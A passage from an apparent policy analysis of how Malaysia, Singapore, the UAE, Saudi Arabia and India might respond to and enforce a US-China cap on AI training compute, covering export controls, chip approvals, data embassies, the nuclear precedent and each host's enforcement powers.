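Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore was sharing information with Washington and trying to "work out a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). He did not say whether this would allow American inspectors into Singaporean data centers. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said three days later that Singapore was also reviewing its own rules and monitoring. He added that it needed evidence from other countries because it could not investigate abroad (The Straits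 Times, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*, 2026).

Singapore has reasons to help the United States quietly. American warships and military aircraft use its bases under a 1990 agreement, now extended to 2035. Singapore's air force trains pilots in the United States and has ordered American F-35 fighters. But China is Singapore's largest trading partner in goods, and openly enforcing American restrictions on Chinese companies could put some of that trade at risk. China has much less reason to object when Singapore prosecutes people for fraud.

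### What each government protected first

Malaysia at first protected the rental business. In June 2025, when Washington was mainly worried about smuggling, the trade ministry defended the right of data centers to choose their customers, and the permit introduced a month later did not restrict that right. In November 2026 the United States threatened the supply of chips, and Malaysia changed its position within days. On November 18, the day before the new rule took effect, Johari said that data center operators unwilling to follow American rules should not operate in Malaysia. He was still asking Washington what the rules required, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later the second finance minister said, "We will comply."

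The threat was already starting to look real. News outlets reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, though Singapore could not confirm the reports (The Korea Times, *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*, 2026).

Even so, Malaysia has conceded only what it had to. It told operators to drop seven companies that Washington had already blacklisted, but it has not asked them to drop Chinese tenants in general. On December 1 Johari urged operators to go ahead with their projects and said less advanced chips were unaffected. Operators with large Chinese customers must have American licenses by February 17, 2027. If the licenses don't arrive, Malaysia will face a harder decision about whether to press those operators to cut those customers off.

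Singapore was protecting its reputation for honest trade and its right to decide which laws it enforces. This put less rent from Chinese companies at risk than it would have in Malaysia. Singapore was also investigating companies for false declarations well before the scandal, while Malaysia acted mostly when the United States pressed it.

Neither government has yet had to side with the United States under pressure from China, which has directed its complaints about the American rule at Washington. The events of 2025 and 2026 are therefore good evidence that both will give in when the United States threatens their chip supply, but much weaker evidence of what either would do if China cut off parts or trade in return.

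A cap that both the United States and China supported would largely remove that danger. Malaysia would probably accept it quickly, since it has already accepted American rules that no treaty required it to follow. It might be more reluctant if the cap limited total compute, because that would restrict American tenants as well as Chinese ones.

Singapore would probably care more about the legal form. Its policy rules out enforcing other countries' unilateral controls. A United States–China agreement would not be unilateral, but Singapore would have had no part in making it. A treaty that Singapore could sign would solve this, as would a resolution of the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Singapore has also made exceptions. In 2022 it imposed its own export controls and financial restrictions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, without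 a Security Council resolution.

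## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Members of the ruling families control the main AI companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whereas in Malaysia and Singapore private companies own most of the data centers and the government regulates them. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He also chairs MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund. Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

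To comply with a cap, both men would have to limit companies they oversee. Both governments also want their own AI models, so they could lose more than rent if a cap limited training.

### Models of their own

The UAE has already trained a model that a strict cap would have banned. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government laboratory, released Falcon 180B. The model has 180 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the laboratory trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total was roughly:

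6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training Falcon took nearly four times as much computation as the Scher draft would allow, although a limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a run about 260 times as large as Falcon's. Falcon's developer trained it on Amazon's cloud, so the UAE did not need to own the chips.

Some later Emirati work needed much less computing power. K2 Think, which G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, builds on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The Scher draft would allow 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model of that size, enough for about 500 billion tokens. Under a strict cap, the UAE could therefore keep adapting other countries' models but could not train a frontier model from scratch.

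Saudi Arabia has less experience with very large models. Humain's Arabic chatbot runs on a version of its ALLaM model with 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Falcon's size.

### What G42 gave up, and what the UAE kept

G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and its investment fund held shares in ByteDance. In late 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. A few months later the company said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board.

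American suspicion of G42 had been growing. In January 2024 the chairman of a House of Representatives committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on the company, alleging links to firms that support China's military. G42 denied any connection to China's government or military industry. The letter is evidence of Washington's suspicion, but it does not show that G42 sent advanced chips to China.

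The UAE as a whole kept most of its Chinese ties. Its trade with China was worth about $100 billion in 2024. The Chinese shipping company COSCO runs a container terminal at Abu Dhabi's Khalifa Port, Emirati telecoms companies use Huawei equipment, and the Emirati and Chinese air forces trained together in China in 2023 and 2024. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), notes that the state funds ADIA and Mubadala still invest in China.

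The UAE has also refused an American offer when the conditions were too demanding. In 2020 the United States agreed to sell it F-35 fighter jets, but American officials wanted limits on Huawei's role in the UAE's national phone networks, which would have been expensive to replace. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, citing restrictions on its sovereignty and the cost. It did give way that year over a single building site, stopping construction at Khalifa Port after American officials said that China was building a military facility there. The UAE said it had never agreed to host a Chinese base.

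### A large campus and an uncertain number of chips

During Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a technology partnership and a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. G42's partners on it include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Zanon (2026) reports in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

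Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The first large approval was much smaller. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The approvals came with security and reporting conditions.

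Even 35,000 chips would be enough to break a strict cap. If each equals about 2.3 H100s, the ratio for Blackwell chips implied by the American licensing threshold, they would supply the compute of roughly 80,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their peak:

80,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 31,000 seconds, or about 9 hours

10^27 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 31 million seconds, or about a year

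It is much less clear how many chips have arrived. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE and licenses to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes an expansion that includes a data center in the United States, so some of those 16,000 chips may not be in the UAE.

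The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were due in 2026. Using the earlier rack and cooling figures for Johor, that would power about 73,000 chips, twice as many as G42's 2025 approval covered. In September G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was going as planned, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. This account comes from the builder and does not include the number of chips running.

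### The price of license-free chips

In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it much easier for the UAE to get advanced AI chips. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, receive the chips in the UAE without a license. The exemption also covers G42 and its cloud division, Core42. Other Emirati companies still need licenses, though BIS says it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably. All end users must be approved too, so G42 could not use the exemption to import chips for ByteDance.

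G42 and Core42 have this status only until April 6, 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must ask BIS to renew it. The rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. Export control lawyers said in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) that they had never seen such a requirement. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring the company.

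American ownership would damage one of G42's main products. The company offers "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they will keep legal control over their data. American investigators with a warrant can demand data that US companies hold anywhere in the world, so an American-owned G42 could not easily make that promise.

If G42 came under American ownership, a cap that counted chips by owner would count its chips toward the United States' total instead of the UAE's. Washington would gain legal control over the chips but have less room under the cap for other American companies. The UAE might no longer need a large allowance, but it would have lost control of the company it was relying on to compete in AI.

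The exemption for Emirati government agencies has no expiry date and covers the armed forces, so Washington could let G42's status lapse without cutting off the government's chip supply. The exemption excludes state-owned companies and government contractors, so ministries could not simply import chips for G42 to run.

### Saudi Arabia has bigger plans than purchases

Saudi Arabia started later than the UAE and has fewer privileges. Humain was founded in May 2025, when Nvidia announced that it would supply the company with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years, beginning with 18,000. On the day that 35,000 chips were approved that November, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000. In October 2026 it announced a further deal for about 27,000 chips, or 4.5 percent of the planned 600,000.

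Humain expects to start installing about 6,000 of those 27,000 chips in the last quarter of 2026. It plans to add the other 21,000 from mid-2027, but The National reports that these still depend on final agreements. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the deal's 84 megawatts. Humain aims to have about 3 gigawatts by 2030, about 36 times the deal's capacity.

Park describes Saudi Arabia's position as a license that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user, whereas the UAE has a standing status in American regulations. She suggests that defense ties and compliance explain some of the difference. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but it is unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement. The UAE's framework also took 14 months to become a rule. On the same timetable, Saudi Arabia's November 2025 agreement would lead to one around January 2027, but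 Park warns against relying much on the timing.

Along with that agreement on AI, Trump and the crown prince signed a defense agreement. Trump also said he would sell Saudi Arabia F-35s and named it a major non-NATO ally. The Senate has not approved the defense agreement as a treaty, so a later president could abandon it more easily than he could a treaty. Saudi Arabia therefore has strong reasons to please the present administration, but less assurance that the next one will reward it for doing so.

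Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said that the company will not buy Huawei equipment, but this promise covers only Humain. Huawei has operated a cloud region in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and Alibaba runs another through a joint venture with Saudi partners. Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia has made its main AI company acceptable to the US government without asking others in the country to drop Chinese suppliers.

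Oil gives the kingdom another reason to keep those ties. In 2024 China bought about 1.6 million barrels of Saudi crude a day, roughly a quarter of the kingdom's crude exports. Stopping suddenly would be expensive for China because it would have to replace the oil, but it could buy more from Saudi Arabia's competitors over time. The Saudi government depends on oil income, so it would have to take that possibility seriously.

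### Data embassies

Saudi Arabia has also proposed letting foreign law apply inside some of its data centers. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for public comment, and the consultation closed the following month. The draft describes three arrangements:

- In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data center for its own use, with privileges like those of an embassy.
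- In an extended hub, a company would run the data center under the foreign state's law.
- In a virtual hub, a provider in Saudi Arabia would hold customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom had approved.

Even if the law passed, a private hub would still need an agreement between the two governments before it could serve as a data embassy. No Gulf state had a data embassy in operation as of late October 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. The closest working example is in Luxembourg, where Estonia has kept copies of important government databases since 2019. Luxembourg's officials can't enter the site without Estonia's approval.

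Unlike Estonia's backup copies, a Saudi hub could contain enough chips to train a large model. If an American company ran 50,000 chips in Riyadh under American law, Saudi officials might need American permission to inspect the servers or demand customer records, and Chinese inspectors would need it too. A Chinese company could ask for the same arrangement under Chinese law. The United States and China would then each be responsible for checking their own companies in Saudi Arabia, and neither would have much reason to trust the other's results.

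Under the Scher draft, Saudi Arabia would normally be responsible for those chips, but a hub agreement might transfer part of its jurisdiction to the foreign state. If the cap measured computing power by territory, the chips would count toward Saudi Arabia's limit even though Saudi inspectors could not freely examine them.

Negotiators could avoid most of these problems by writing inspection rights into every hub agreement. Saudi Arabia would also keep control of electricity and customs, so it could count the chips that arrived and cut off a data center that refused inspectors. The draft mainly concerns legal power over data, and it need not give up control over hardware. But Saudi Arabia hopes to attract foreign governments by promising not to interfere, and a right of inspection would make that promise less attractive.

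### What the war changed

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and another in Bahrain. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit the Bahrain site because Amazon had helped provide intelligence to the American military, a claim that has not been established.

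Iran has threatened other sites. In March the Guards declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, according to 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Reuters. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE and released a video of what they said was its location. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

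The danger has spread to Saudi Arabia. On October 10 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's main airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. The kingdom then postponed its annual investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was due to speak.

The war has made American protection more valuable to both countries, since they need air defenses that China has not offered on a comparable scale. It has also made their relationship with the United States more dangerous, because Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces. The UAE did gain something from its cooperation, as the July chip rule cites its "key role" in advancing American interests during the war.

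Construction has continued, but four people told Reuters that the UAE's planned 5-gigawatt campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase is expected to stay on its original site. Officials are considering air defenses and underground buildings, and they may put military data centers inside mountains.

These changes would make a cap harder to verify. A network of data centers needs more inspectors than a single campus, which is easy to watch. Satellites might find underground data centers from the heat they have to release, but analysts would have more trouble estimating their size. The UAE would be especially unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into a military data center inside a mountain. The July rule already allows its armed forces to import AI chips without an American license, and even a fairly small military site could break a strict cap.

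Attacks may also make American companies less willing to put their most valuable training runs in the Gulf. Under a cap that counted chips by territory, companies would have to weigh the extra computing power there against the risk of losing it. They can more easily move inference users to another data center if one is hit.

### A cap negotiated without them

The strongest reason to expect both countries to follow Washington is that China cannot soon replace what they need from the United States. G42 gave up its Chinese investments and equipment to get American chips. Both countries buy American weapons and depend on American help against Iran. Much of the capacity they are building will serve American companies, which could leave if either government broke an agreement that Washington supported. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by EnterpriseAM, sees a "genuine lock-in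 effect" between those companies and the Gulf and does not expect American politics to reverse it.

Yet each concession came with conditions, and both sides keep reopening the terms. The UAE left the F-35 talks when it found the conditions excessive. Washington set an expiry date on G42's chip access, which creates an occasion to ask for more. Washington also has other partners in the region. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* that on November 23, 2026, it approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, up to 200,000 of which would go to data centers owned by American companies.

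The UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge gives Washington a reason to keep it satisfied. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In November, funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a possible $20–30 billion OpenAI financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. An Abu Dhabi company also paid $500 million for 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced chip approvals. No public evidence shows that it did, but a later administration might want to review agreements that looked like favors.

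The Emirati and Saudi relationships with the United States over AI look more like deals than lasting alliances. Both governments have given up Chinese technology in the companies where Washington demanded it and kept it elsewhere. Such deals could still hold for many years if neither side finds a better offer.

Whether the UAE's rulers accepted a cap negotiated without them would probably depend most on how strict the cap was. They might welcome a limit of 10^27 FLOP because it would hold back American and Chinese developers first. G42 would need about a year to reach that limit, even using all of its 35,000 approved chips. The UAE could then narrow the gap with the United States and China without outspending them.

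A limit of 10^24 FLOP would be much harder for the UAE to accept. It would bar the country from training another model on the scale of Falcon, as it did in 2023, and would give American and Chinese inspectors power over much smaller projects. Threatening to stop new chip deliveries might not be enough, because the UAE could break this limit with chips it already had. The United States would probably have to use its influence over American operators and the UAE's reliance on its military protection, or offer something in return, such as guaranteed access to the best American models. The UAE would have good reason to ask for this access before signing.

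Saudi Arabia would probably accept a limit on training more easily, since it has less experience with large models and few chips of its own. A limit on total compute would hurt it more. Humain has built almost none of its planned 3 gigawatts, so an allowance based on existing capacity would leave Saudi Arabia far behind the UAE. The crown prince would have little reason to accept such an allowance unless it let Saudi Arabia add capacity.

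## India

India and China fought a deadly border clash in 2020. India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, and kept Huawei out of its 5G networks. It buys American weapons but has no defense treaty with the United States. Domestic demand could fill many data centers. Mint's *The great compute buildout* reports that ChatGPT alone has more than 100 million users in India. India has stayed outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years because it objects to rules that let a few powers keep what everyone else must give up. Indian officials would see a cap run by Washington and Beijing in much the same way.

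### Announced and built

India had nearly 1.8 gigawatts of data centers operating by mid-2026, up from about 0.4 in 2020, Mint reports. That is slightly more than Singapore has, though India has more than 200 times as many people. Developers plan far more, but forecasters disagree about how much will be built. A minister projects 26.3 gigawatts by 2031–32, according to S&P Global's *How Indian states are reshaping the data center landscape* (2026). Boston Consulting Group, cited by Mint, expects 6 to 8 gigawatts by 2030. ICICI Securities counts more than 10.5 gigawatts for which developers have so far only secured land, according to *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026).

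The American commitments below come from Mint, and the Indian ones from the Financial Express article *How India’s financial sector is powering a 12 GW data center expansion*.

| Company | Commitment | Progress by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion | Campus in Visakhapatnam under construction |
| Microsoft | $20.5 billion | Large data center in Hyderabad opened in August |
| Amazon | Over $21 billion, 2026–2030 | Expanding in Mumbai and Hyderabad, after investing $9 billion since 2016 |
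| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | Mostly a plan |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Mostly a plan |

In February 2026 the government reported nearly $70 billion of investment already under way and another $90 billion in announced projects (Press Information Bureau, *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub*, 2026). The Reliance and Adani pledges together exceed that total, so most of the pledged money is probably many years away.

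### A tax holiday for exported compute

The 2026–27 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until March 31, 2047, on income from overseas customers they serve from India, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Budget Paved Way for Tech Investment with Tax Certainty*. To qualify, a foreign company must buy its data center services from an Indian company, which can be its own subsidiary. It must also sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India taxes as usual.

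Suppose an American cloud company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million a year running a data center, and the parent sells the compute to customers in Singapore. Under the budget's proposed rule for related companies, the subsidiary can declare a profit of 15 percent of its costs, or $15 million. At a tax rate of about 25 percent, India collects roughly $3.8 million from the subsidiary and nothing on the parent's earnings in Singapore.

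The treasury would therefore lose little if a cap drove foreign users away. State governments might mind more. They compete for data centers by offering cheap land, electricity subsidies and tax refunds, and a halt to construction would waste much of that effort.

The tax holiday could also help India enforce a cap. The government must approve each foreign company and each data center by name, so officials could withdraw a valuable exemption from a company that broke the rules. Malaysia has no comparable list of approved companies and data centers. But the published conditions for India's tax holiday don't require companies to report how many chips they have or who uses them.

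### American chips without a trade deal

India can import advanced American chips more easily than Malaysia. The November remote-access rule named Malaysia and four other countries and restored license requirements for several older groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). India has not belonged to any of those groups since 2011. Indian operators are affected only by the worldwide limits on renting to Chinese companies.

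American analysts worry more about India's power supply than about smuggling. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told Hindustan Times, in *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, that the main question is whether India's grid can support the data centers. In Business Today's *New rules of AI chip access*, an analyst at Counterpoint Research says Nvidia sees India as a growth market rather than an export-control risk. India has also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

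The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule was less generous to India. It would have placed India in a tier below eighteen close allies and capped it at about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though Sahu and Rao (2025) list four ways for India to get chips, including exemptions for small orders. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the greater risk was how middle-tier countries would adapt to the rule over time.

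India and the United States have promised closer cooperation. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), issued that February, includes plans for much more trade in AI chips and for joint work on export controls. It also sets an 18 percent American tariff on Indian goods. But the statement is only a framework for an agreement that the two sides have not signed.

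India had held out for months before accepting that framework. It refused to open its farm and dairy markets as far as Washington wanted, even after the penalty over Russian oil raised American duties on many Indian goods to 50 percent, according to Financial Express' *India-US trade deal*. The Supreme Court ruling that upset Malaysia's trade agreement also undercut India's framework, two weeks after it was announced. On November 25 Washington proposed a new 25 percent tariff, which would fall to 17 percent with a trade agreement, ETV Bharat's *US Largely Puts Tariff Framework In Place, Says Goyal* (2026) reports. Negotiators met again from November 30 to December 2 without signing anything.

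Indian exports to the United States grew by about 14.5 percent in April–October 2026 despite tariff threats, according to Free Press Journal's *India-US Trade Deal Close To Finalisation*. India's trade minister complains that he has had to redraft the deal repeatedly because American law and policy kept changing. After that experience, India would probably want any American promise about chips written into the cap itself.

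### The nuclear precedent

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states. China, India's rival, had done so in 1964. If India had joined, it would have had to give up nuclear weapons for good while China kept them. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign.

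In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their rules. From 1992 the group required countries outside the five recognized nuclear powers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities before they could buy reactors or fuel, which India refused to do.

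India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States stopped most aid, arms sales and government credit, Japan froze new loans, and the UN Security Council condemned the tests unanimously. Washington began waiving its sanctions within months and lifted most of them in 2001.

The restrictions on nuclear trade lasted longer. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exception for India. India offered to open 14 of its 22 reactors to international inspectors and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which decides by consensus, exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection.

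India got its exception without signing the treaty, but the treaty still recognizes the same five nuclear powers, a distinction India had called discriminatory. The United States changed its policy mainly because it wanted a strong partner in Asia as China grew. Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the treaty, asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. While India waited for the exception, it ran short of uranium, and by 2008 the shortage had left its reactors running at roughly half of their capacity.

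The exception also left India outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which sets the rules for nuclear exports. CFR's *Export Controls* notes that India has joined the other three main export-control groups and applied to join the NSG. China has opposed India's membership since India applied in 2016.

A compute cap could copy India's 2008 nuclear deal with the United States by opening India's civilian data centers to inspectors but not its military ones. India would probably find that attractive, but the United States and China might not, because a military data center can train the same models as a civilian one.

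### Why chips are different

India withstood the nuclear restrictions because it built its own reactors and mined some of its own uranium, but it cannot make advanced AI chips. Its first large chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat, will use manufacturing methods more than a decade behind those used to make Nvidia's chips.

In the past, India could also switch between rival suppliers. When the United States stopped sending fuel to the Tarapur nuclear plant, India obtained it at different times from France, China and Russia. Under a joint cap, India would have no rival supplier of chips to turn to.

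India would also be less able to wait than it was with nuclear weapons. It waited 34 years between its first nuclear test and the exemption, but an AI chip may be worth running for only about five. If India lost its supply of chips, its computing power would shrink within a few years, even if a cap also stopped the United States and China from expanding theirs. India would therefore have much more reason to negotiate early than it had in 1968.

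The comparison also understates one of India's strengths. American companies had little invested in India's reactors, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed more than $56 billion to its data centers, so stopping chip deliveries would hurt those companies as well as India.

### The terms India would probably want

India has not said what it would want from a compute cap, but it has often said how other countries should make rules for technology. At the United Nations in September 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global digital rules that protect national sovereignty. At the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, he included national sovereignty among his principles for AI and said the technology should not become a monopoly. The summit's declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, was voluntary and emphasized wider access to AI.

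India has also voted against rules it disliked. In December 2023, it was one of four countries to oppose a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It preferred to keep the subject in an existing forum that decides by consensus, where India can block a decision.

India's hardest demand to meet would be equal treatment. Boston Consulting Group estimates that India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has about 3 percent of global data center capacity. India would probably reject a cap that froze each country's present share, for the same reason it rejected the 1967 cutoff date in the nuclear treaty. In climate negotiations, India has argued that limits should take account of population and past emissions. If negotiators divided compute by population, India would get about as much as China. Neither the United States nor China would agree to that, but India could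 open with that demand and settle for room to grow.

India would also want to keep training its own models. The IndiaAI Mission, a government program that subsidizes computing power, has more than 40,000 chips available. If they were all H100s working together at 40 percent of their peak:

40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^19) ≈ 63,000 seconds, or about 17 hours

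10^27 ÷ (1.6 × 10^19) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

The real times would be longer, because the chips belong to several providers and many are less powerful than an H100. India could accept a limit of 10^27 FLOP without giving up anything it can do today. It would probably refuse the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP unless it got an exemption for its national models.

India may care as much about having a say in decisions as about the numerical limits. China could veto India's admission to the Scher draft's Executive Council, much as it has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A Security Council resolution might reassure Singapore, but it would do less for India because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and India does not. China would probably have to promise India a place before India signed.

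### Whom India might help

India is unlikely to provide hidden capacity for China. Its government has required approval for investment from China since 2020, and although relations have improved since 2024, the border dispute remains unresolved. Indian operators depend on American chips and customers, and could lose both if they helped China evade the cap. Chinese developers would also be wary of training their best models in a rival country, where Indian intelligence might copy them, and could look for space in Southeast Asia instead.

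A private company might still help China without the government's approval. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than a thousand advanced servers to Russia. A Chinese developer could similarly rent Indian compute through a company that hid the real user. Such a failure of supervision is much more plausible than a government plan to help Beijing.

American companies would find it easier to exceed the cap in India. Google will own and operate its Visakhapatnam campus itself, and it plans to install chips of its own design, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales records. Google could not hide the buildings, because a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 100 megawatts and satellites reliably detect sites a tenth that size. But because India has so many AI users, an operator could plausibly claim that a cluster was answering their questions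 while it was training a model.

Inspectors could check that claim if India let them in. India would probably object strongly to Chinese inspectors at sites that hold its citizens' data, and China would be reluctant to rely on American inspectors to catch American companies. Without inspectors acceptable to both countries, an American developer could exceed the cap without a secret deal with the Indian government. Inspectors from countries that both India and China trusted would reduce this risk.

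A deliberate arrangement to hide American training seems less likely. India would be taking a risk for American companies that keep control of their models, and if the arrangement were exposed, it would ruin India's argument for equal rules. After the tariff disputes, India would also want something in advance, perhaps chips or access to the best models. The United States might find it simpler to hide a training run at home.

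India would have the strongest motive to exceed the cap for its own models. It has also hidden a strategic project before. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test, and the United States pressed India to stop. Before the 1998 tests, Indian engineers worked largely at night and timed their activity to avoid the satellites, and American intelligence missed the final preparations. A military data center of a few megawatts would be harder to find than a test site analysts already know about.

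India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and eventually tested nuclear weapons openly, rather than signing the treaty and secretly breaking it. If India also stayed out of a strict cap on computing power, the United States would have to shut down the campuses that its own companies are building there to enforce the Scher draft's terms for countries outside the agreement.

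## Whether hosts could and would enforce a cap

A host that joined a cap would have to know where the data centers are, count the chips in them, identify the users, learn what the chips are doing, and stop anyone who broke the limit. The ratings below are rough judgments based on each host's own laws in late 2026. They leave out the conditions that Washington attaches to chip licenses, which a later administration could drop.

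| Step | Malaysia | Singapore | UAE | Saudi Arabia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the sites | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fair |
| Count the chips | Weak (import count proposed) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Identify the users | Weak (disclosure proposed) | Fair | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Learn what the chips are doing | None | None | None | None (foreign-law hubs proposed) | None |
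| Stop a violator | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Large data centers need land, building approval and a lot of electricity, so every host can find out where they are. Singapore decides who may add capacity, and Saudi Arabia makes data center companies register with its communications regulator. India's national government is in a slightly weaker position because state governments handle most approvals.

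Counting chips is harder because export-control laws deal mainly with goods that leave a country. Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) introduced a permit system in July 2025 that covers advanced chips shipped abroad, but not chips that arrive in Johor and stay there. A company must file a form 30 days before it ships the chips, naming the end user and the intended use. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to RM20 million, according to MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*.

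Malaysia's permit guideline would still be useful under a cap because it defines advanced chips by performance. It covers any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, including Nvidia's H100. Although Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced the permit as a rule for American chips, officials could use the same definition to count Huawei chips.

Since November 2023, India has required companies to get authorization to import servers, mainly to encourage local manufacturing. The authorizations give officials a record of shipments, but a server can contain AI chips or ordinary processors, so the record is not a count of AI chips.

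India also has the broadest duty to identify customers. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency ordered data centers and cloud companies to record each customer's name, ownership and reason for using the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. The order also covered virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and several VPN companies removed their servers from India rather than comply. AI tenants could also move, so such a duty would work better if all the hosts imposed it.

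No host requires anyone to report what AI chips are computing, and none makes it a crime to train too large a model. To enforce a cap, officials would have to use other powers, such as withdrawing a permit or a tax exemption. The Gulf governments could instead give orders to the companies they control. Malaysia's trade minister said during the Megaspeed case that he could not see what law applied to chips used inside the country.

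Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* that many Southeast Asian governments have the political will to stop Chinese companies from getting restricted chips but lack the expertise. They probably do lack the expertise to trace ownership through several countries. But asking investors who will use their chips takes little expertise, and Malaysia had not done so.

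### What the building's owner can see

A colocation operator knows which company signed the lease, how much electricity it uses and roughly how much data it sends, but the tenant controls the servers and usually encrypts the traffic.

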